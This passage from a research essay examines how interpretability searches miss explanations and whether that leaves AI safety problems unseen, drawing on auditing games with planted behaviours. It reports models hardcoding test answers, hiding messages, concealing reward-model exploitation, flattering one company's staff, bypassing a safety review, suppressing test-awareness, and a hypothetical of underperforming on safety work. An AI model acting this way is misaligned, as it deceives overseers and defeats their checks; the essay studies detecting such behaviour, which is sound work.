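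Their model assumes that one candidate is right and that its true quality is higher than that of all the others by Δ. Each score has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. The luckiest of the n − 1 wrong candidates then gains about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). This gain equals Δ when the number of candidates is

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

The largest useful width is √n̂, rounded down. It is 1 for Δ = σ, 2 for Δ = 2σ, 9 for Δ = 3σ and 54 for Δ = 4σ. A modest improvement in the score therefore permits a much wider search.

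The study tested two scorers on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. The noisier one was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts its own text. The other was a process reward model, which another group had trained to assess whether each step is correct.

| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Reward model, width 1 | Reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
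| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The results support the claim that a better scorer makes a wider search worthwhile. They don't test the formula itself, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ and never reached a width at which the reward model stopped helping. They stopped at width 4 because of the compute required.

Random noise also can't explain why selecting by perplexity would give worse answers than no selection. With 16 candidates and Δ equal to σ, the formula gives a largest useful width of 1, yet the highest-scoring candidate is right 26 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for a random pick. If the losses for Llama and Mistral are real, perplexity probably gave systematically better scores to certain wrong steps, perhaps because they were fluent, which would be a scoring error. The losses may also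 be partly due to chance, since the standard error for Llama at width 4 was 3.4 percentage points.

### What carries over to explanations

The assumption that only one candidate is right fits neuron formulas better than language-model reasoning. Sampling more reasoning steps produces more right steps as well as more wrong ones. But once a search over formulas has found the best one, each further candidate is another formula that could be mistakenly chosen instead.

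The assumption of independent errors fits less well. "Table AND dining room" and "table AND NOT kitchen" share a concept, and the program scores them on the same pictures, so their errors are related. This leaves fewer independent chances of a fluke than formulas, so the values for luck in the table above are probably too high. But scores are noisiest for concepts with few labelled pictures, so a wide search will tend to favour formulas that contain them.

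Wrong candidates also differ in how wrong they are. A near miss such as "table AND dinette" may be good enough for a researcher, so selecting it instead of the correct explanation can do little harm.

A larger dataset also reduces the noise in an IoU score, whereas more questions wouldn't make perplexity a better measure of reasoning. Doubling the number of independent pictures halves σ², which roughly squares n̂. Yan and colleagues' bound for accuracy scores shows the same relationship. Going from a thousand candidates to 15.4 billion raises the number of inputs needed only from about 2,100 to about 5,400.

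Even so, by Dalal and colleagues' formula, searching 15.4 billion candidates is useful only if the gap Δ is at least 6.8σ. If Δ is 0.004 in IoU, σ would have to be below 0.0006.

### Testing the remedies

The simplest check is to search for explanations using one set of pictures and score the best one on another set. In the example of the meaningless neuron, the best explanation's IoU would fall from 0.046 to about 0.020, showing that the higher score was due to chance.

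Held-out pictures are less effective for finding the right formula. Suppose the program rescores its best 1,000 formulas on a second, equally large set of pictures and picks a new winner. If the right formula has a true IoU of 0.040, its chance of winning rises from 7 to about 37 percent. Searching both sets together would raise it to about 71 percent, but would leave no new pictures to check the result on. Held-out pictures from the same dataset also have the same gaps in evidence.

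Rijnbeek and Kors (2010), in *Finding a short and accurate decision rule in disjunctive normal form*, used held-out data to choose rule length. Their program, EXPLORE, uses two thirds of its training data to search exhaustively for the best rule with one condition, then two, and so on. It stops when a longer rule does no better on the remaining third, then uses all the training data to find the best rule of the chosen length. On 12 datasets, its rules averaged 86.9 percent accuracy with 3.6 conditions. Eight other rule learners averaged between 81.8 and 86.0 percent, with 5.5 to 1,920 conditions.

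Rijnbeek and Kors say this contradicts Quinlan and Cameron-Jones, and agree with Segal, an earlier researcher, that a faulty score could have caused the original result. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search, because the other programs also build different kinds of rules. But it shows that exhaustive search can generalize well with a limit on rule length, and that a narrower search can overfit badly. On one set of mammogram data, EXPLORE reached 83.5 percent accuracy with three conditions, while CN2, which uses beam search, reached 77.2 percent with 284.

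Length penalties compensate for the fact that there are more long formulas than short ones. In the neuron example, chance alone gives the best three-concept formula a lead of about 0.013 over the best single concept. A penalty can cancel that lead, but it can't help choose among the 15.4 billion three-concept formulas, because they all receive the same penalty. It can also rule out a correct formula for being long. *Beyond Occam's Razor* adds that such penalties effectively assume an exhaustive search, so they are too harsh when the program has tried only a small part of a large space.

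Another remedy is to correct the score for the number of candidates tried. Dalal and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected luck from the winner's score, though they haven't tested this. In the neuron example, this would reduce the score from 0.046 to 0.020, and the neuron would no longer count as a detector. But subtracting the same amount from every formula's score doesn't change which one wins. The correction affects the choice only when candidates come from groups of different sizes, such as short and long formulas.

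Corrections of this kind have worked in rule learning. Mozina and colleagues found that the m-estimate removes only part of the optimism, and that adjusting for the comparisons made during the search greatly improved predicted probabilities. *Extreme Value Correction* develops a general correction from the statistics of the largest of many random values. *A Process-Oriented Heuristic for Model Selection* estimates a rule's error on new cases from the search that produced it. Using this estimate made the rule learner CN2 more accurate on a large majority of datasets and simplified its models.

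The correction must count every candidate the winner was chosen from, including those never scored exactly. La Rosa and Gilpin's program computes the exact IoU of only 47 formulas per neuron on average, but its winner is the best of 15.4 billion. A correction based on 47 candidates would remove far too little of the luck from the winner's score. For an interpretability agent, the count should include the hypotheses it tried and rejected.

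Researchers can measure how well formulas score by chance without assuming that errors are independent. They can shuffle a neuron's activation maps among the pictures, which removes any real connection with the labels, and run the same search again. If the best formula for the real neuron scores no higher than those for the shuffled versions, there is little reason to believe it. With the fastest of the new guided beam searches, 20 shuffles would take about 40 minutes per neuron on Broden. An optimal search would take at least 32 hours at its average time per run, and probably longer, because it is slowest when no formula fits well.

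Causal tests provide new evidence about the top-scoring formula. If a formula implies that a neuron responds to tables only in dining rooms, a researcher can change the room behind a table and see whether the activation falls. A formula that scored highest by luck will often fail such a test. But if researchers test hundreds of formulas this way and keep the best, its score will again be partly due to luck. For circuits, patching already supplies the score, so a fair test needs new prompts or a different intervention.

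### Why a narrow search is not a cure

The errors of beam search protect researchers from flukes, but too weakly to make the errors harmless or useful. In the neuron example, comparing 53,775 formulas instead of 15.4 billion still leaves about two thirds of the luck in the winning formula's score. A real beam search may leave even more, because it builds on formulas that have already scored well on the same pictures.

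A narrow beam can also lose the right formula even without noise, as in the dining-room example. Over-searching comes from a fault in the score or the data, and a narrow search can hide that fault without correcting it.

Researchers could use La Rosa and Gilpin's programs to test how much this matters for neurons. They would run the beam search and the optimal search on half of the pictures, then compare the resulting formulas' scores on the other half. If the beam search's formulas scored higher, they would need more pictures or a better score before they could trust either search.

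## Do missed explanations leave safety problems unseen?

Researchers hope that interpretability will reveal safety problems that ordinary testing overlooks, such as a hidden loyalty or a harmful response to a rare request. If a search can miss the best explanation of a neuron or circuit, it might also miss one of these problems. The argument has four premises:

1. Searches miss explanations that fit better than the ones they return.
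2. The misses are systematic, falling mostly on conjunctions, exceptions, rare conditions and backup parts.
3. Dangerous mechanisms tend to have those forms.
4. No other check catches what the search missed.

Experiments support the first premise directly and the second partly. The third rests mostly on analogy with behaviours that researchers designed. Researchers have tested the fourth on models with planted behaviours, where other checks often did better than interpretability tools.

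### A rare combination of two conditions

Suppose a language model flatters people from one company when they ask for feedback on their research. A unit inside the model fires only when the user asks for such feedback (A) and works at that company (B). The table shows how often this happens in a million inputs.

| Formula | Inputs covered | Firing inputs covered | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 10 | 0.001 |
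| B | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 |
| A AND B | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |

A beam search can build "A AND B" only if it keeps A or B after the first step, and rare concepts easily push both out. A word that occurs in one of the ten firing inputs and in 50 others has an IoU of 1/60, about 0.017. A long list of concepts probably contains many such words. Once concepts scoring above 0.01 fill the beam, the search never tries "A AND B". An optimal search would find it, because the bound for extending A or B with AND is 10/10.

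All this assumes the dataset contains the ten inputs. If a researcher draws 10,000 of the million at random, the chance of getting at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. In the other 90 percent of samples the unit never fires, so even an optimal search would fail for lack of evidence. The researcher would need to draw about 260,000 inputs for a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the ten.

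One firing input in the sample isn't enough to identify the right formula either, because every formula that holds for that input and no other has an IoU of 1.0. "A AND B" then ties with descriptions of whatever else was unusual about the message.

The usual scoring method could also give the right formula a low score. If this unit had weak, noisy activations on other inputs, the 0.5 percent threshold that Mu and Andreas used would count 5,000 of the million inputs as firing, and "A AND B" would score only 10/5,000, or 0.002. A wider beam would not fix this, because it helps only when the beam search dropped the formula.

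### What searches miss

The best evidence for the first premise comes from cases where someone ran a better search or already knew the answer. Beam search missed the best formula for 7 to 28 percent of neurons in four image networks, and most circuit discovery errors on InterpBench were missed edges.

Language models may do better when the task is to explain a behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied four odd behaviours whose causes Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour, but not its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 and asked for their five best guesses, ten times each. For every behaviour,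 both models included the known cause in their first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. The researchers expect a frontier model to rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to find an approximately correct hypothesis.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) came to almost the opposite conclusion. They trained hidden behaviours into language models and had an agent look for them. They write that checking a hypothesis against the evidence was easy, but generating the right one was hard. One model hardcoded the answers to the test cases when it couldn't solve a programming problem. A sparse autoencoder showed the agent a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour.

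The disagreement probably arises because the guessers started with different information. Karvonen and colleagues supplied the behaviour and asked for its cause. The agent in AuditBench had to identify the behaviour from everything a model might do wrong, as does an auditor looking for unknown problems. Four behaviours are also a small sample, and the people who described them already knew the causes.

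Good evidence supports the second premise for conjunctions, which La Rosa and Gilpin's beam search often lost, and for backup components, which circuit searches tend to drop. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no according to hidden rules, and measured what happens as a rule combines more conditions. Each input had ten fields, and each rule used between one and four of them. In a scenario about violating a safety policy, for example, the answer might depend on the level of oversight, whether logging was on and the estimated risk.

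Another language model received ten random inputs with the trained model's answers and had to infer the rule. In some runs it also received the output of an interpretability tool. One such tool, relevance patching, uses gradients to estimate how much each field contributed to an answer. The table gives the share of the rule's fields that this other language model named, for models trained to give answers without explanations.

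| Fields in the rule | Answers only | With relevance patching | With sparse autoencoder features | With circuit tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100% | 95% | 88% |
| 2 | 75% | 90% | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 39% | 61% | 47% | 44% |
| 4 | 28% | 46% | 32% | 32% |

More search would hardly have helped. Zhong and colleagues also tried a program that generated 200,000 decision trees, kept those that agreed with all ten answers and predicted new answers by majority vote. On four-field rules, it was right 58 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the language model. The program sampled trees at random, so its search was incomplete, but a complete search would also have had only ten answers to work with. Even with every threshold fixed, there are about 14 million ways to choose four fields and assign yes or no to the 16 combinations of their values, and ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish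 at most 1,024 of them.

So complex rules are harder to recover, as the second premise predicts, but the main cause here was an evidence gap. Relevance patching narrowed the gap by supplying evidence from inside the network. In one scenario, whether a field was in the rule accounted for 56 percent of the variation in relevance patching scores, but only 2 percent for the logit lens, which reads off the words that an internal state points towards. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being examined, whether or not it was in the rule.

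### Whether dangerous mechanisms are the hard ones

The main argument for the third premise is that developers notice and correct harmful behaviour that appears in ordinary conversations, so the harmful behaviour that remains after testing should be behaviour that needs unusual conditions. Tests can miss such conditions even when they occur regularly in use. If a condition holds for one input in 100,000, a test with 10,000 inputs will usually miss it, but it will occur about 100 times a day in a service that handles ten million requests a day.

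Missed explanations could plausibly leave safety problems unseen, but there is no representative sample of dangerous mechanisms to check this against. Some of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench appear only under narrow conditions. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Another hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when it believes it is generating synthetic data. Other models flatter the user or promote themselves in most conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this mixture, so its proportions are not evidence of how often real problems depend on rare conditions.

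Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviours that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, collects a model's answers to real user conversations and other prompts, flags anything unexpected, and then edits the prompt to find the cause. An investigation costs one or two dollars. Some of the causes were very simple. One model helped an employee covertly bypass a safety review because of a line in its instructions to be "direct, honest, and bold". This safety problem depended on a single condition, and changing that one line was enough to expose it.

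But CHIVE's procedure favours simple causes. It samples 30 answers to each prompt and drops any behaviour that appears in fewer than 30 percent of them. For their evaluation, Karvonen and colleagues also removed cases with vague causes and edits that changed several things at once. A behaviour that needs a rare combination of conditions would seldom pass these filters. The evidence that networks have backup parts comes from harmless tasks, such as completing a sentence about John and Mary, and doesn't show that harmful behaviours are especially likely to rely on such parts.

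### Auditing games

The fourth premise is easier to test. In an *auditing game*, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour or goal, and people or agents who don't know what it is try to find it.

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025, and three of four human teams found the model's hidden goal, as Sheshadri and colleagues recount. The model had been trained on invented documents describing 52 preferences supposedly shared by reward models, which are programs that grade a language model's answers during training. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. According to Anthropic, the model put chocolate into every recipe and asked for tips.

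Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this model to auditing agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which succeeded if they discovered that the model knew it was exploiting known errors in reward models. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without seeing any training data. In a typical run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations, and found mentions of "known reward model biases".

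Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had features for particular habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. The researchers had trained them on general text that didn't include the invented documents. No search through the existing features could have closed this language gap. Versions of the natural language autoencoder trained on a later layer also mentioned particular habits but not reward models.

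The same experiment produced a clear search failure. Agents with access to all the training data did worse than agents that could search only the early data, which contained the invented documents. The agents limited to early data often found the documents almost at once by searching for "reward model". Those with full access assumed the cause lay in the later stages of training and mostly looked there.

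AuditBench extends the idea to 56 models, each with one of the 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours by training the models either on documents that describe the behaviour or on conversations that demonstrate it, then trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent had 16 runs on each model with each tool.

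| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied contexts in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's answer must start with | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

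The top three tools sample the network's behaviour without examining its internals. Each uses a second language model to generate up to 100 different prompts at a time, which gives the agent a much wider sample of behaviour. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

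Tools that read or change activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40 to 47 percent on models trained with documents and with the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by about four percentage points. The tools sometimes made a large difference for a single behaviour. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations. But it succeeded in 15 when it could see many answers with varied openings.

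The model that favours Anthropic researchers resembles the unit in the rare-combination example because its behaviour depends on a rare condition. Chatting with the model seldom exposed this behaviour, and no tool that used activations helped. When the agent could get the model to write user messages, it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. Many of the imagined users claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent only had to follow up on that claim.

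In these games, another check often caught what the interpretability tools missed. That counts against the strong form of the fourth premise, but even the best tool failed in 42 percent of runs. The agent was also allowed ten guesses, which makes success easier and means that a successful run can include nine false leads. Stronger agents might change the ranking, because this agent's poor use of its tools was part of the problem.

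Planted behaviours may be unrealistically easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits in small language models, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that most versions showed the habit about equally often. Interpretability tools still found the habit much more easily in some versions than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers had mixed examples of it into the model's normal training instead of adding them at the end, and usually much harder when the model had learned it by imitating another model's answers. A tool's success rate depends partly on how the researchers planted the behaviour.

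### Predicting what an edit will change

CHIVE provides a test that needs no planting. In one investigation, the language model Gemma-3-27B claimed in 26 of 30 answers that the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the investigating agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, showing that the original names had misled the model.

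Karvonen and colleagues turned such results into claims that a given edit would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and estimated the chance that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

None of the tools improved the predictions, as measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the tools changed AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the settings, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. The result was similar for a second model under study and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts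 and settings, without success.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but those were already visible in the conversation. The predictor needed the causal link between them. The natural language autoencoder's output stated such a link for only 0.6 percent of the claims in which the edit actually changed the behaviour.

This result counts against tools that only read activations, but it is weak evidence about missed explanations. Every claim already contains a candidate cause, so the predictor has to judge a hypothesis without having to think of one. The test also excluded patching and other interventions, because they would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to predict.

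### When nobody can find the cause

Suppose a company finds that its language model completes fewer coding tasks when they are framed as safety research than when the same tasks are framed as product work. The model never mentions that it is doing worse, and interpretability tools don't reveal why.

This would not prove a search error. There might be a language gap, especially if the drop came from many small influences that have no short description. There might also be an evidence gap, if the framing of a task always varied with something else. If someone later found the cause, they could check whether the earlier methods could have expressed it and how it would have scored.

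Such a case would fit the third premise quite well, since the behaviour depends on context and is easy to mistake for ordinary failure. It would fit the fourth less well, because comparing matched tasks revealed the drop without any explanation of the mechanism.

### How much safety depends on explanation

One reply to the whole argument is that safety requires detecting problems, which may not need a full explanation. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* proposes judging an explanation by whether it lets an expert notice that something is wrong. By that standard, a rough explanation can be good enough. In the rare-combination example, B has an IoU of only 0.01, but an alarm that went off whenever B held would catch all ten cases. It would also raise 990 false alarms in a million inputs, which a small team could review.

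But a search using IoU won't return B, because a word that occurs in just one of the ten firing inputs and nowhere else has an IoU of 0.1, ten times higher. An alarm based on that word would miss nine of the ten cases. A score that gives more weight to recall would therefore suit auditors who only want detection. Many missed explanations would then do no harm, because the broad description would already cover the dangerous cases.

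Most of the failures in this section suggest that search is not the bottleneck, even if explanations matter. Ten examples were too few to identify a four-field rule, and the sparse autoencoders had no feature for reward-model bias. The most effective tools in AuditBench worked by collecting more varied behaviour. An auditor with a limited budget would probably gain more from better inputs than from a wider beam search. Search did fail when agents looked in the wrong part of the training data or didn't follow up a good clue, but a mathematically complete search over a fixed list of formulas would not have prevented either failure.

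The third position is that no single method has to catch everything. Barez and colleagues treat interpretability as one method among several and discuss how it can work alongside behavioural tests. If one check misses 40 percent of problems and another independently misses 30 percent, only 12 percent will get past both.

Results from AuditBench suggest that different checks miss different problems. With chat alone, the agent found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and its habit of deferring to mistaken users in 17. With Petri's transcripts added, it found the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. Agents that read the transcripts questioned the model about a third as often, so it may be better to run such checks separately than to give them all to one agent. But two checks that use the same prompts, or hypotheses from the same language model, are likely to miss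 the same rare condition.

Relying on other layers is hardest where behavioural tests can't be used. Samuel Marks, one of CHIVE's authors, makes this point in a commentary published with *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. He took the null result as evidence against the tools, but had never expected them to be most useful on behaviours that anyone can test by editing a prompt. A harder case is a model that refrains from serious harm only because it recognizes a test. Changing how realistic the test is should show whether this is the reason, but it is very difficult to build a convincing scenario in which a model could kill someone.

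Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer some evidence that interpretability can help reveal unseen safety problems. They read activations from Claude Opus 4.6 during 16 evaluations. In ten of these, more than 5 percent of the transcripts contained signs that the model suspected a test, and in seven of the ten it never voiced that suspicion. The signs became more common when the researchers steered the model towards believing it was in a test, and tended to become less common when prompts were more realistic.

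Nobody can check such readings against the truth, so nobody knows how many cases they miss. They are also easy to over-interpret. In a blog post about CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues discuss the statement that a model viewed its bypass of permissions as legitimate. That statement is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it viewed doing so as illegitimate, which is a causal claim. They advise treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

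### What an auditor should report

An auditor who reports finding no hidden behaviour may have searched carefully for a week or asked only a few dozen generic questions. The auditor should describe the space searched, the rule for stopping and how often the search found behaviours planted to test it, so that readers can tell the difference.

The search space includes both the hypotheses and the data. The auditor should list the concepts, connectives and maximum length for formulas, and the layers, inputs and text positions for a tool that reads activations. These details can determine the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 random tokens from each response, and on a test involving blackmail they detected the model's awareness of being tested less often than the model openly expressed it. The passages that expressed it were a small part of very long responses. If 20 tokens out of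 3,000 carried the signal, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them only 28 percent of the time.

If none of n random inputs shows a problem, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the problem affects fewer than about 3/n of such inputs. For 10,000 inputs, the limit is 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the frequency of the rare combination in the example. The calculation also assumes that the auditor would recognize the problem. The report should also describe any filtering. Karvonen and colleagues state that they started with 4,433 claims about Gemma and used 1,294, so readers can see how much the selection removed.

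A search might stop when it proves that no better formula remains, when it reaches a fixed number of attempts or when its budget runs out. If an optimal search stops early, the auditor can report the highest remaining bound. For an agent, the auditor should report every hypothesis the agent tried, including those it rejected, and the number of separate runs. Chat alone exposed the opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. At that rate, an auditor would need about 47 independent runs for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

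To measure recall, someone other than the auditor should plant behaviours in copies of the model. The auditor should then look for them with the same methods and budget as in the real audit. The planted set should include conjunctions, exceptions, rare triggers and behaviours with backup parts, with a separate success rate for each. It should also use several training methods, because the training method greatly affected the results of Szablewski and colleagues. A small set gives an imprecise estimate. If an auditor finds 8 of 10 planted behaviours, for example, the true rate could be from about 44 to 97 percent. Some copies should have nothing planted in them, to show how often the auditor reports a problem that isn't there.

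Planted cases can also show why an audit fails, because the auditor knows the right answers and can work out whether each miss came from the search, the language, the score or the data. For real audits, Karvonen and colleagues also suggest separating what was visible in the transcript from what only the interpretability tool revealed. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the tool found the problem or only confirmed what the transcript already showed.
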